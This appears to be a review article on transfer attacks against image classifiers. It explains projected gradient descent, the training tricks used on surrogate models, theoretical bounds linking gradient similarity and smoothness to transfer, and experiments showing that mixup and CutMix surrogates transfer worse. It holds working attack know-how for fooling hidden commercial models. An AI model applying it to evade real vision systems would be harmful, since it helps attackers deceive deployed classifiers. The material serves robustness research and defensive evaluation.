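# How the Training of a Surrogate Model Affects the Transfer of Its Adversarial Examples

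## Transfer attacks and the choices made in training a surrogate

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have studied such images since 2013. An image built to fool one classifier will often fool another that the attacker has never had access to. This property, called transferability, lets an attacker target a system whose parameters are private, such as a commercial image-recognition service. The attacker trains or downloads a classifier, finds alterations that fool it, and submits the altered images to the target system.

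The surrogate is the attacker's own model, and the target is the hidden model under attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the usual setting, in which the attacker has full access to the surrogate, including its architecture, parameters and gradients, but no access to the target's parameters or gradients, and sends the target no queries while crafting the images. In a white-box attack, by contrast, the attacker has full access to the target, and in a query-based attack they query the target and adjust the images based on its outputs. *The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2024) reports that query-based attacks often need several thousand queries. A transfer attacker gets no feedback from the target, so they have to learn about its weaknesses from the surrogate.

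A transfer attack depends heavily on the surrogate, which the attacker can train however they like. A company training a classifier for a product wants high accuracy on new images, and its engineers commonly get it by blending training images together, softening the labels, and penalizing large weights. An attacker also needs a reasonably accurate surrogate, because one that misclassifies ordinary images is unlikely to be useful, but past that point they want gradients that carry over to other models. Several of the techniques that raise accuracy make transfer worse.

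Most work on transfer took the surrogate as given and refined the procedure for crafting images against it. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024), Zhang, Hu and colleagues observed that the field had no consensus on how to build a better surrogate. They varied the training recipe rather than the crafting procedure, and tracked the smoothness of each model's loss and the similarity of its gradients to the target's. The question also matters to defenders, who will think a system safer than it is if they test it with images that transfer badly from the surrogate.

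### How the attacker crafts an image

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image to increase the surrogate's loss J, the number that training is designed to reduce, while the weights stay fixed. Let x be the original image, y its true class, ε the perturbation budget (the most that any pixel may change) and α the step size. The attack runs as follows.

1. Start from x, usually with a small random change inside the budget.
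2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel of the current image xₜ. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus, and move every pixel by α in that direction.
4. Project: if any pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit, and keep all values in the valid range for an image.
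5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

Steps 2 to 4 fit on one line:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) ]

If a pixel has value 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, five upward steps would bring it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. In a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen class, the attacker replaces y with that class and changes the image to lower the loss.

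Papers differ in the step size they use. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used α = 0.15ε and 10 rounds for transfer attacks, so a pixel that keeps moving in one direction exceeds the limit in the seventh round and the projection clips it back. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, divided the budget evenly over 10 rounds, so no pixel can exceed it.

Two additions to this loop are very common. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running sum, gₜ = μ·gₜ₋₁ + (the new gradient divided by the sum of its absolute values), and steps along the sign of gₜ. This steadies the direction and helps the attack escape local optima specific to the surrogate. Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the image, with a set probability, before each gradient computation, so that the perturbation cannot depend on one exact pixel alignment.

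### Success rates and budgets

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that fool the target model. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the class the attacker picked in advance, which is much harder, so its success rates are lower.

Papers differ in what they count as a successful transfer. Zhang and colleagues count an untargeted transfer as successful only if the surrogate and the target both classify the original image correctly and both misclassify the altered one. Wang and colleagues simply report the target's misclassification rate on the altered images. Requiring the surrogate to be wrong rarely changes the result much, because a strong attack with full access to the surrogate nearly always fools it. Requiring the original image to be classified correctly can matter more. A target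 with 95% accuracy misclassifies 5 images in 100 before any attack, and those errors could be mistaken for successful transfers. Many experiments therefore use only original images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly.

Budgets are written as fractions of 255 because pixel values run from 0 to 255. The three common ones are 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, or about 1.6%, 3.1% and 6.3% of the full range. The choice of budget affects which differences between surrogates an experiment can detect. Zhang and colleagues attacked a DenseNet121 target (a convolutional network) using a surrogate with standard training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Their untargeted success rate was 70.7% at 4/255 and 98.6% at 16/255. A better surrogate could raise the rate at 16/255 by at most 1.4 points, so a worse surrogate is much easier to detect at that budget than a better one.

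*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) raises a related concern about the large budget. It describes untargeted attacks at 16/255 as the commonly used protocol, finds that a high success rate under this protocol can come simply from the choice of surrogate, and concludes that the setting can overestimate transferability. Its own primary protocol uses a small budget. Although the surrogate's influence is a nuisance when comparing attack algorithms, it is the effect of interest here, and small budgets or targeted attacks, where success rates are further from the ceiling, are better settings in which to look for gains.

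### The training tricks

Here, standard training means training on unmodified images with hard labels, which assign probability 1 to the true class and 0 to every other class. Each trick below changes this standard training.

Mixup blends two training images, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportion. With images xᵢ and xⱼ, labels yᵢ and yⱼ, and a random number b between 0 and 1:

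mixed image = b·xᵢ + (1 − b)·xⱼ
mixed label = b·yᵢ + (1 − b)·yⱼ

Suppose xᵢ is a picture of a cat, xⱼ is a picture of a dog, and b is 0.7. A pixel with value 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The label becomes 70% cat and 30% dog, and training pushes the model to output those proportions for the blended image. Zhang and colleagues draw b from the Beta(1,1) distribution, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

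CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. The mixed image is M⊙xᵢ + (1 − M)⊙xⱼ, where the mask M is 1 at pixels taken from xᵢ and 0 at pixels taken from xⱼ, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. For example, a 16×16 patch of a dog image pasted into a 32×32 cat image covers 256 of 1,024 pixels, so the label is 75% cat and 25% dog.

Cutout blanks out a random region of an image and leaves the label unchanged, so a cat with its head blanked out is still labeled entirely as a cat. RandAugment also leaves the label unchanged, but it picks a few operations at random from a fixed list, such as rotations, shears, and changes of contrast or color, and applies them all at the same strength. Its two settings are the number of operations and the strength. RandAugment matters for transfer mainly because widely downloaded models are trained with it.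 For example, the standard vision transformers that Zhang and colleagues tested were fine-tuned with both mixup and RandAugment. An attacker who downloads such a model as a surrogate is therefore using these augmentations, even without having chosen them.

Label smoothing changes the label but not the image. With m classes and a smoothing amount p, the true class gets probability 1 − p and each of the others gets p/(m − 1). For ten classes and p = 0.1, the true class gets 0.9 and each of the other nine gets about 0.011.

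Weight decay works on neither images nor labels. It adds a penalty on the size of the model's weights θ, so that training minimizes L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where L is the ordinary training loss and λ sets the strength. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η this is the same as shrinking all the weights slightly at every step:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)·θ − η·∇L(θ)

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.005% per step, which adds up over tens of thousands of steps.

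Cutout and RandAugment change the images, label smoothing changes the labels, and mixup and CutMix change both. Zhang and colleagues treat all these changes as shifts away from the original data distribution, and suspect that changing the labels harms transfer more than changing the pixels.

### Mixing images during the attack

Some papers report that mixing images *improves* transfer, but in those papers the mixing happens during the attack rather than in training. The surrogate's weights stay fixed, and the attacker blends other pictures into the image under attack before computing each gradient in the PGD loop. This changes only the points at which the attacker computes gradients, whereas mixup in training changes the model that supplies them.

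The best-known method of this kind is Admix. Before developing it, Wang and colleagues tried ordinary mixup, blending both images and labels, while crafting adversarial examples with momentum on an Inception-v3 surrogate. The success rate on the surrogate fell from 100% to 71.8%, and transfer changed little, going from 43.6% to 44.2% on Inception-v4, from 42.4% to 41.1% on an Inception-ResNet, and from 35.7% to 39.0% on a ResNet-101. They suggested that mixup gives the second image as much importance as the first, which obscures the image under attack, and that the blended label adds the gradient of an unrelated class.

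Admix fixes both problems. It computes gradients on γ·(x + η·x′), where x′ is a picture from another class, η is a small weight (0.2 in the experiments, and unrelated to the learning rate above) and γ scales the brightness of the whole image. The label stays that of x. At each step, the attack averages the gradients over 15 such images, made from three added pictures at five scales each. With the Inception-v3 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, it fooled Inception-v4 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the same scaling without added pictures. Some of that gain may come from averaging 15 gradients instead of five.

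Successors have pushed further. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability*, noticed that the mixup loss splits into two terms, one for each image's label:

J(mixed image, mixed label) = λ·J(mixed image, y₁) + (1 − λ)·J(mixed image, y₂)

Here λ is the mixing proportion. Their method, MIST, takes the gradient for each image from its own term only. The unrelated class then does no damage, and the second picture no longer has to be faint. Across eight surrogates on ImageNet, MIST averaged 87.90% success on the other models, against 69.70% for Admix. It also uses 30 mixed images per step, twice as many as Admix, so the comparison is again not quite equal. Unequal comparisons are a general problem in the area. After reviewing hundreds of papers, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) complained in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*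 of missing evaluation standards and comparisons that may be unfair.

Mixup is one of many augmentations used both in training and in attacks. Yun and colleagues tried 46 augmentations inside the attack loop, including CutMix and Cutout, and searched for effective combinations. Their best combination reached an average transfer rate of 91.8% against adversarially trained ImageNet models, compared with at most 82.5% for earlier attacks. They distinguish their work from studies of augmentation during training.

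Crafting a perturbation is often compared to training a model, an analogy the Admix paper takes up from earlier work. The perturbation can overfit to the surrogate just as a model can overfit to its training set, and augmentation reduces overfitting in whatever is being optimized. This may explain why the same operation helps transfer when used in the attack but hurts it when used in training. In the attack, augmentation makes the perturbation less overfitted to the surrogate, so it works on more models. When augmentation is used to train the surrogate, the surrogate generalizes better to new images, but its gradients don't necessarily align with those of other models.

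### The experimental design that recurs

Much of the controlled evidence on training tricks comes from experiments by Zhang and colleagues that share one design, with one surrogate architecture for each of two image collections. For CIFAR-10, which has 32×32 images, they trained a ResNet18, a convolutional network of modest size, from scratch for 200 epochs (passes through the data). For ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the much larger ImageNet with 224×224 images, they took a ResNet50 already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for 50 epochs.

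For each trick they chose five strengths, trained three surrogates at each strength from different random seeds, and reported the average and the spread. The four tricks in the table below therefore required 60 surrogates per dataset.

| Trick | What the strength controls | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Probability of mixing a training image | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | the same |
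| CutMix | Probability of mixing a training image | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | the same |
| Cutout | Maximum side of the blanked region, in pixels | 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 | 80, 100, 120, 140, 160 |
| Label smoothing | Probability taken from the true class | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | the same |

At the strongest settings, Cutout can blank out a little over half the image, and label smoothing of 0.5 leaves the true class with only half the probability. Common recipes smooth by about 0.1, so the mild end of the table is a better guide to how an ordinary downloaded model would behave. Zhang and colleagues also tested their gradient penalties and SAM, an optimizer that favors weights whose neighbors also have low loss, at five strengths each, and restricted the range so that every model stayed above 90% accuracy. They used seven strengths for adversarial training. Its budgets, such as 0.01 or 1, limit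 the overall length of the perturbation across all pixels, so they are not directly comparable to 4/255 or 8/255, which cap the change to each pixel.

They then attacked four targets per dataset, all with architectures different from the surrogate's: ResNet50, VGG16, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10, and VGG16, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and Xception on ImageNette. They used PGD, untargeted and targeted, at all three customary budgets, and repeated the untargeted runs with AutoAttack, a stronger ensemble of attacks, to check that the conclusions did not depend on PGD. By default the targets had standard training. Real targets may well be trained differently, and in a separate experiment Zhang and colleagues trained targets with the tricks as well.

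Two features of this design limit how widely its results apply. On ImageNette, each trick is used only during fine-tuning, on a network already trained on ImageNet without it, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is one reason Cutout behaves differently on the two datasets. The grid also omits RandAugment and weight decay, so evidence on those two has to come from elsewhere.

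## What theory says about smoothness and gradient similarity

A transfer attacker changes an image to increase the surrogate's loss, hoping that the target's loss will also increase. Researchers have linked transfer to two measurable properties. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients at the same image. Smoothness is how little a model's loss gradient changes as the image changes. The theory begins with a few lines of algebra and leads to probability bounds that are weaker than they look.

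### A small step along the surrogate's gradient

Write Jₛ and Jₜ for the losses of the surrogate and the target, and gₛ and gₜ for their gradients with respect to the pixels at an image x. (The subscript t now stands for the target, not for a round of the attack.) If the attacker adds a small change δ to the image, the target's loss changes almost linearly:

Jₜ(x + δ) ≈ Jₜ(x) + δ·gₜ

Suppose δ may have total length r, measured across all pixels together. An attacker with full access to the target would point δ along gₜ and raise the target's loss by r‖gₜ‖, the most that any step of that length can achieve. A transfer attacker points δ along gₛ instead, and the loss rises by

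r · ‖gₜ‖ · cos(gₛ, gₜ)

The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box gain that transfers. At this order, transfer depends on the direction of the surrogate's gradient but not its length, so a training trick that only shrinks the gradient everywhere doesn't weaken the attack.

This argument goes back to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, USENIX Security 2019). According to Zhang and colleagues, that paper found that transfer rises with gradient alignment and falls with the complexity of the surrogate.

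Zhang and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.141 between the gradients of a ResNet18 surrogate and a VGG16 target, both with standard training on CIFAR-10. That is an angle of about 82 degrees, which would be a very weak similarity in a space of few dimensions but is nearly eight standard deviations above chance for CIFAR-10 images. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), and the cosine between two random directions in 3,072 dimensions averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√3072, or about 0.018.

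If the target's gradient has length 2 and the step has length 0.5, a white-box step raises the loss by 1.0, a transferred step raises it by 0.14, and a random step raises or lowers it by about 0.02. The transfer attacker needs a step about seven times as long to match the white-box attacker. A step that long is feasible against an ordinary undefended network, because a white-box attacker can usually fool one with a change well inside the customary perturbation budgets.

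PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient, so the cosine isn't quite the right quantity for it. The corresponding fraction weights each pixel by the size of the target's gradient there. It is the share of the weight where the two gradients' signs agree, minus the share where they disagree. If the entries of the two gradients behaved like correlated normal variables, this fraction would equal the cosine on average. A cosine of 0.141 would then mean that the signs agree on about 57% of the weight and disagree on 43%.

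### Why a direction goes stale

The linear approximation is accurate only near x, and the region where it is accurate shrinks as the curvature of the loss increases. The Hessian of the loss with respect to the image is a matrix, 3,072 by 3,072 for CIFAR-10, whose entries give the rate at which the gradient at one pixel changes when another pixel changes. Its largest eigenvalue, σ, is the rate at which the gradient changes along the direction in which the loss curves upward most sharply. Zhang and colleagues define a model's smoothness as the average of σ over the data distribution, and its upper smoothness as the maximum of σ over that distribution. A smaller value means a smoother model.

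After a step δ the gradient is roughly g + Hδ, where H is the Hessian. A step along the most curved direction changes the gradient by about σ times the step's length, so at a length of ‖g‖/σ the change is as large as the original gradient. For surrogates whose gradients have length 1, that step length is 2 if σ = 0.5 and only 0.1 if σ = 10. For comparison, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a step of length √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

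The same point follows from the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. If the curvature along the way stays within σₛ, a step of length r along gₛ raises the surrogate's own loss by at least

r‖gₛ‖ − ½σₛr²

For the smoother surrogate, this guarantee is 0.0975 at r = 0.1 and 0.75 at r = 1. For the rougher one, it is 0.05 at r = 0.1 and −4 at r = 1, which guarantees nothing.

PGD recomputes the gradient every round, which solves the problem for fooling the surrogate. Whether it also solves the problem for transfer depends on how much the surrogate's gradient turns during the attack and whether the target's gradient turns in a similar way, which the algebra does not determine. In a ten-round attack, if the surrogate's gradient barely turns, all ten steps go in nearly the same direction and each contributes its 14%. If the gradient turns to a new direction after every step, and those turns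 are peculiar to the surrogate, only the first step is aligned with the target's gradient and the gain falls to a tenth of that. If the target's gradient turns in a similar way, the gain is not reduced.

It's worth seeing that for a single step the surrogate's curvature does not enter at all. The corresponding guarantee for the target is

r‖gₜ‖·cos(gₛ, gₜ) − ½σₜr²

and it contains the target's curvature only. (At a cosine of 0.141 it runs out at a step seven times shorter than the white-box guarantee does.) The case for a smooth surrogate rests on the path that a multi-step attack takes, and so on the assumption that sharp turns in the surrogate's loss are mostly its own quirks. Zhang and colleagues put the intuition this way: similarity describes how well the gradients align at the original image, and smoothness governs how far that alignment carries into the region around it. On that reading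 smoothness should matter little at very small budgets and more at large ones. They also connect it to the complexity that Demontis and colleagues studied, which reflects how many local optima the surrogate's loss has. A smoother loss has room for fewer and wider optima within the budget, so an attack is less likely to end in one that exists only on the surrogate.

### The lower bound

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) turned these ideas into a theorem in *TRS*, which proposes a defense. The defense trains several models together and adds a penalty to their ordinary loss. The penalty, averaged over every pair of models, discourages adversarial examples from transferring between them. The theorem measures smoothness by a global constant β, which limits how fast the gradient can change between any two inputs. Zhang and colleagues kept the structure of the proof but replaced β with the upper smoothness,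 which never exceeds β and which experimenters can estimate from a sample of images. They later corrected an error in their proof that a reader, Yuhang Zhou, had pointed out. The corrected version is as follows.

With success counted in Zhang and colleagues' strict sense (both models right before the change and both wrong after it), the bound uses these quantities:

- q, the share of altered images that fool the surrogate (1 − α in the original notation);
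- γₛ and γₜ, the error rates of the two models on unaltered images;
- r, the limit on the length of δ;
- S_min, the smallest gradient similarity at any image in the distribution;
- cₛ and cₜ, two thresholds for how far δ must reach along each model's gradient before that model errs.

The thresholds compare the loss of the likeliest wrong class y′ at the altered image with the loss of the true class at the original, with an allowance for curvature:

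cₛ = min over images of [ min Jₛ(x + δ, y′) − Jₛ(x, y) − ½σₛr² ] / ‖gₛ‖

cₜ = max over images of [ min Jₜ(x + δ, y′) − Jₜ(x, y) + ½σₜr² ] / ‖gₜ‖

Here σₛ and σₜ are the upper smoothness of each model. The probability of a successful transfer is then at least

q − (γₛ + γₜ) − [ r(2 − q) − q·cₛ + q·r·√(2 − 2S_min) ] / (r − cₜ)

The proof takes four steps.

1. A transfer can fail in four ways: either model errs on the original, or either model gets the altered image right. The chance of failure is at most the sum of the four chances, which produces the terms q, γₛ and γₜ and leaves one unknown, the chance that the target classifies x + δ correctly.
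2. If the surrogate errs on x + δ, its loss on the true class must have risen past its loss on some wrong class. Curvature can account for only part of the rise, so on at least a share q of the images δ reaches at least cₛ along the surrogate's gradient.
3. Two arrows of length 1 whose cosine is S have tips √(2 − 2S) apart. Swapping the surrogate's gradient direction for the target's can therefore reduce the reach of δ by at most r√(2 − 2S). On those same images δ reaches at least cₛ − r√(2 − 2S_min) along the target's gradient, and on the rest it reaches at least −r.
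4. The target can still be right only where the reach along its gradient falls short of cₜ. The average reach from step 3 limits how often this can happen, by the same reasoning as Markov's inequality.

The bound rises when the attack fools the surrogate more often and when either model makes fewer errors on ordinary images. It also rises with gradient similarity, through the square root, and with the smoothness of the surrogate, because a smaller σₛ raises cₛ. For example, suppose r = 0.5, the attack always fools the surrogate, cₜ is zero, and the image that determines cₛ has a gradient of length 1. Cutting σₛ from 4 to 2 then raises cₛ by 0.25 and the bound by 0.5.

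Replacing the constant β with the upper smoothness weakens one step of the argument. The Taylor remainder involves the Hessian at some point between x and x + δ, which β covers, but the upper smoothness covers only the unaltered images. A network may well bend more sharply just off the data than on it. The upper smoothness also ignores strong downward curvature, because it uses only the largest eigenvalue. Zhang and colleagues can measure the upper smoothness, but their argument needs an extra assumption about curvature near the data.

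### Testing the bound at measured similarities

A lower bound on a probability is informative only when it is above zero. The easiest test is to give every other term its most favorable realistic value. Let the attack always fool the surrogate (q = 1), let both models be perfect on unaltered images, set cₜ = 0, and set cₛ = r, its maximum, since δ cannot reach further than its own length. Everything then cancels except

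1 − √(2 − 2S_min)

which is positive only when the similarity exceeds 0.5.

| Gradient similarity | Bound with all other terms at their best |
|---|---|
| 0 (perpendicular gradients) | −0.41 |
| 0.141 (standard ResNet18 and standard VGG16) | −0.31 |
| 0.224 (the highest value in the same set of measurements) | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 |

At the measured similarities, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of transfer is −31%, or −25% for the best-aligned pair. Because a probability can't be negative, these bounds give no information about how often attacks transfer. The measured success rate of attacks from the standard ResNet18 against VGG16 was 42.3% at 4/255, the smallest commonly used perturbation budget.

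More realistic values make the condition even harder to meet. The standard CIFAR-10 surrogate had 94.4% test accuracy, and if the target has the same error rate, the similarity must exceed about 0.61. The theorem also uses the smallest similarity over all images, which is necessarily lower than a typical value like 0.141.

The threshold cₜ is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is small because the target's gradients are large relative to its curvature. But cₜ is a maximum over images, and a well-trained classifier is so confident on many images that its loss gradient there is nearly zero. With σₜ = 1, r = 0.87 (the length of a 4/255 change to every value of a CIFAR-10 image) and one image whose gradient has length 0.01, the curvature term alone is about 38. The proof requires cₜ to be below r, so the bound doesn't apply in such a case. The bound would apply if cₜ were negative,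 but that would require the target's loss on every original image, measured against its true class, to be higher than its loss on the altered copy, measured against some wrong class. An accurate classifier is unlikely to meet that condition.

Much of the looseness comes from step 3. If δ lies exactly along the surrogate's gradient, its component along the target's gradient is 0.141r, as the first-order argument showed, but the inequality in step 3 allows it to be as low as −0.31r. A sharper inequality would not help much, because the gradients are 82 degrees apart, so a δ only 8 degrees from the surrogate's gradient can be perpendicular to the target's. Sign steps deviate much further from the surrogate's gradient, by about 37 degrees if its entries are roughly normal. In 3,072 dimensions they rarely deviate in exactly the wrong direction, which is presumably why attacks succeed anyway, but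 a worst-case proof must allow for that possibility.

So the lower bound doesn't establish that smoother or better-aligned surrogates transfer more. Raising it from −0.31 to −0.25 doesn't constrain the probability of transfer, which is never negative. Zhang and colleagues reduce the bound to the form C − k√(1 − S), with C and k positive, and correctly conclude that it increases with the similarity S, but the whole expression can still be negative. They are suitably careful about smoothness, saying that smoother models "might serve as better surrogates", and they use the theorem mainly to choose which properties to measure.

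### The upper bound

*TRS* also contains an upper bound, which assumes that both models share one smoothness constant and one limit on gradient length. Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, a paper at the AAAI conference, separated the two models, since a defender controls the target and has no say over the surrogate. Their bound is the sum of two fractions:

chance of transfer ≤ ξₛ/Dₛ + ξₜ/Dₜ

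Dₛ = Lₛ − r·Bₛ·(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − σₛr²

Dₜ has the same form but uses the target's quantities. ξ is a model's average loss on the data, L is its smallest loss for any wrong label on any unaltered image, B is the maximum length of its gradient, and S_max is the largest gradient similarity at any image. The square root equals the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. Both denominators must be positive for the bound to hold.

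Greater similarity raises the upper bound, as it does the lower bound, but only slightly. The factor in parentheses is 1.71 for perpendicular gradients, 1.76 at a similarity of 0.141 and 1.79 at 0.25. A similarity of 0.25 is roughly the median that Zimmer and Karame measured between a CIFAR-10 surrogate and targets trained at high learning rates.

In Zimmer and Karame's formula, the upper bound on transfer rises with the target's curvature σₜ when similarity is held fixed, because σₜ appears in the denominator with a minus sign. This contradicts their main proposition, which is that a less smooth target resists transfer better because the bound falls as σₜ rises. With invented but moderate values of ξₜ = 0.01, Lₜ = 2, r = 0.1, Bₜ = 5 and S_max = 0.25, the target's fraction is about 1.7% at σₜ = 50 and about 9.5% at σₜ = 100.

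The argument for the proposition is that training the target at a lower learning rate makes it less smooth and also makes its gradients less similar to the surrogate's. Measurements in Zimmer and Karame's extended version (2025) support both claims. As the learning rate fell, the largest Hessian eigenvalue (measured on 100 images) grew, and the median cosine similarity over the 10,000 test images dropped towards zero. The bound then falls only if the loss of similarity outweighs the added curvature. In the example, the added curvature has a much larger effect. Doubling σₜ subtracts 0.5 from the denominator, while a drop in similarity from 0.25 to 0 adds about 0.04. The proposition may still be right about real models, and a sweep over training settings supports it, but the formula doesn't prove it.

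The bound is also hard to apply to ordinary classifiers. A classifier that misclassifies even one image gives a wrong label the highest probability on that image. With ten classes that probability is at least 10%, so the loss on that label, and therefore L, is at most 2.30. A confident mistake brings L close to zero. At a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and a similarity of 0.141, the denominator can be positive only if the model's gradient never exceeds a length of about 1.5 on any image, even if L is 2.30 and there is no curvature. Like Zhang and colleagues, Zimmer and Karame also replace the global constant β with the smaller upper smoothness. This lowers the upper bound, but the proof doesn't show that the true probability stays below the lowered bound.

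A smoother surrogate raises the lower bound on the transfer rate and, if nothing else changes, lowers the upper bound. Smoothness thus narrows the range of possible transfer rates without determining where in that range the true rate falls. It should help an attack transfer when the models' gradients are well aligned and hinder transfer when the gradients are forced apart. This explains how *TRS* can encourage smoothness to reduce transfer between models whose gradients it also pushes apart, while Zhang and colleagues recommend smoothness to an attacker who wants more transfer.

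### The distribution-shift hypothesis

Neither bound covers how a training recipe changes gradient similarity. Zhang and colleagues offer a hypothesis about this. They developed it to explain why surrogates trained on adversarial examples with a small budget transfer better than standard ones, while those trained with a large budget transfer worse.

They can derive the helpful part of that pattern, under an assumption. Adversarial training minimizes the ordinary loss plus the largest rise in loss that a change of length r can cause. If the loss is at a local minimum at the training image, the first-order term vanishes and the largest rise is approximately

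½σr²

Adversarial training penalizes curvature, and doubling the perturbation budget quadruples the weight of the penalty. In experiments, smoothness improved quickly at small budgets and then leveled off, while gradient similarity to other models kept declining.

The decline in similarity has no such derivation, but Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the training data. According to a long-held view, natural images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel patterns, and many adversarial examples lie off it. A larger budget allows more off-manifold images, so the model trains on data less like the originals.

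The hypothesis generalizes this idea to any change of images or labels. Let D be the original distribution of images and labels, and D′ an altered one, such as the distribution that mixup produces. Train one surrogate on D, another on D′, and a target on D, all with the same loss function. Then, if D′ is far enough from D,

average similarity (D′-surrogate, target) < average similarity (D-surrogate, target)

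is likely to hold, with the similarity averaged over unaltered images from D. The reasoning offered is that two models trained on the same distribution should, on average, agree better about gradient directions than two models trained on different ones.

This is a conjecture, with no defined measure of distance between distributions and no threshold for "far enough". It is only about what is likely, so a single augmentation that left similarity intact would not refute it. It also does not explain how a change in the data changes the gradient's direction. Experiments can still look for the trend it implies, which is that more augmentation should reduce similarity, whatever the effect on accuracy.

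Real targets are often trained on altered data too, and a surrogate trained the same way can match them better. Zhang and colleagues measured a gradient similarity of 0.160 between a mixup-trained surrogate and a mixup-trained target, against 0.038 when the surrogate had standard training. They point out that an attacker rarely knows how the target was trained, and their second hypothesis is that a surrogate trained on D aligns better on average over the possible targets. That average depends on how common each training distribution is, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. If most deployed classifiers came from one mixing recipe, a surrogate trained with that recipe might be the better choice.

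Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that, when the surrogate is accurate and the attack reliably fools it, the trade-off between smoothness and similarity correlates strongly with transfer. None of the theorems above implies this, so the evidence for it has to come from measurements.

An attacker can measure smoothness using only the surrogate, but cannot measure gradient similarity to a hidden target. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the gradients of differently trained surrogates with one another and extending the conclusions to unseen targets, because angles obey the triangle inequality. The inequality is true but guarantees little here. If a stand-in model's gradient is 82 degrees from the target's, the inequality guarantees that a surrogate trained with a new method has a gradient within 90 degrees of the target's only when that gradient is less than 8 degrees from the stand-in's.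 Their empirical evidence is stronger. They checked the rankings afterwards with a surrogate and targets of different architectures, and the rankings broadly held.

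## Experiments on mixup, CutMix and Cutout

The distribution-shift hypothesis predicts that a surrogate trained on altered images or labels will have gradients less like the target's, so its adversarial examples should transfer worse. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates that differ only in their augmentation. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNette tables below compare the weakest and strongest settings of each augmentation with standard training. For mixup and CutMix, these settings mix 10% and 90% of the training images.

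### CIFAR-10

The table gives success rates for PGD at 8/255 from a ResNet18 surrogate against a ResNet50 target with standard training. The accuracy figures come from a single seed.

| Surrogate's training | Test accuracy (%) | Untargeted success (%) | Targeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.40 | 79.9 | 39.4 |
| Mixup, weakest | 95.04 | 57.1 | 17.0 |
| Mixup, strongest | 96.13 | 31.3 | 6.1 |
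| CutMix, weakest | 95.45 | 46.4 | 10.7 |
| CutMix, strongest | 95.93 | 19.5 | 2.8 |
| Cutout, weakest | 95.09 | 78.7 | 35.8 |
| Cutout, strongest | 95.79 | 63.9 | 17.4 |

Mixing one training image in ten lowered the attacker's untargeted success by 22.8 points with mixup and 33.5 with CutMix. The largest error bar in the untargeted column is 4.5 points, so the choice of seed can't explain drops this large. The weakest Cutout is indistinguishable from standard training in that column. Even the strongest Cutout, which can blank over half the image, reduced success less than the weakest mixup or CutMix.

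The augmented surrogates rank in the same order on the other three targets (VGG16, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121). On DenseNet121, the easiest of the four to fool, the success rate fell from 93.0% with a standard surrogate to 22.6% with the strongest CutMix. A larger perturbation budget doesn't make up for this. At 16/255, adversarial examples from the strongest CutMix surrogate fooled the four targets between 28.6% and 34.3% of the time, while those from the standard surrogate succeeded between 42.3% and 70.7% of the time at only 4/255.

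Targeted attacks lose proportionally more success than untargeted ones. The strongest CutMix cut untargeted success to about a quarter of its former value and targeted success to a fourteenth. The strongest Cutout reduced untargeted success by a fifth and targeted success by more than half. An untargeted attacker needs only a rough idea of where the target is weak, whereas steering the target to one chosen class requires the surrogate to match it much more closely.

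Every augmented surrogate in the table is more accurate than the standard one. The strongest mixup surrogate is the most accurate, but its adversarial examples fooled the ResNet50 less than half as often as the standard surrogate's did. Accuracy alone does not explain this drop, because the strongest Cutout and CutMix surrogates are within 0.14 points of each other in accuracy, yet one transfers more than three times as well as the other.

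Ordinary mixup and CutMix raised the surrogate's accuracy on new images but reduced transfer, even though Yilin Wang and Farzan Farnia (2022) argued that surrogates that generalize better give more transferable adversarial examples. Their evidence came from spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input. Zhang and colleagues reply that spectral normalization probably helps by making the surrogate smoother, and point out that the augmentations with the smallest gap between training and test accuracy gave the worst transfer. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues lists surrogate training among the ways to raise transfer, saying that it improves generalization and reduces overfitting to a single architecture. That may be true of training methods designed to raise transfer.

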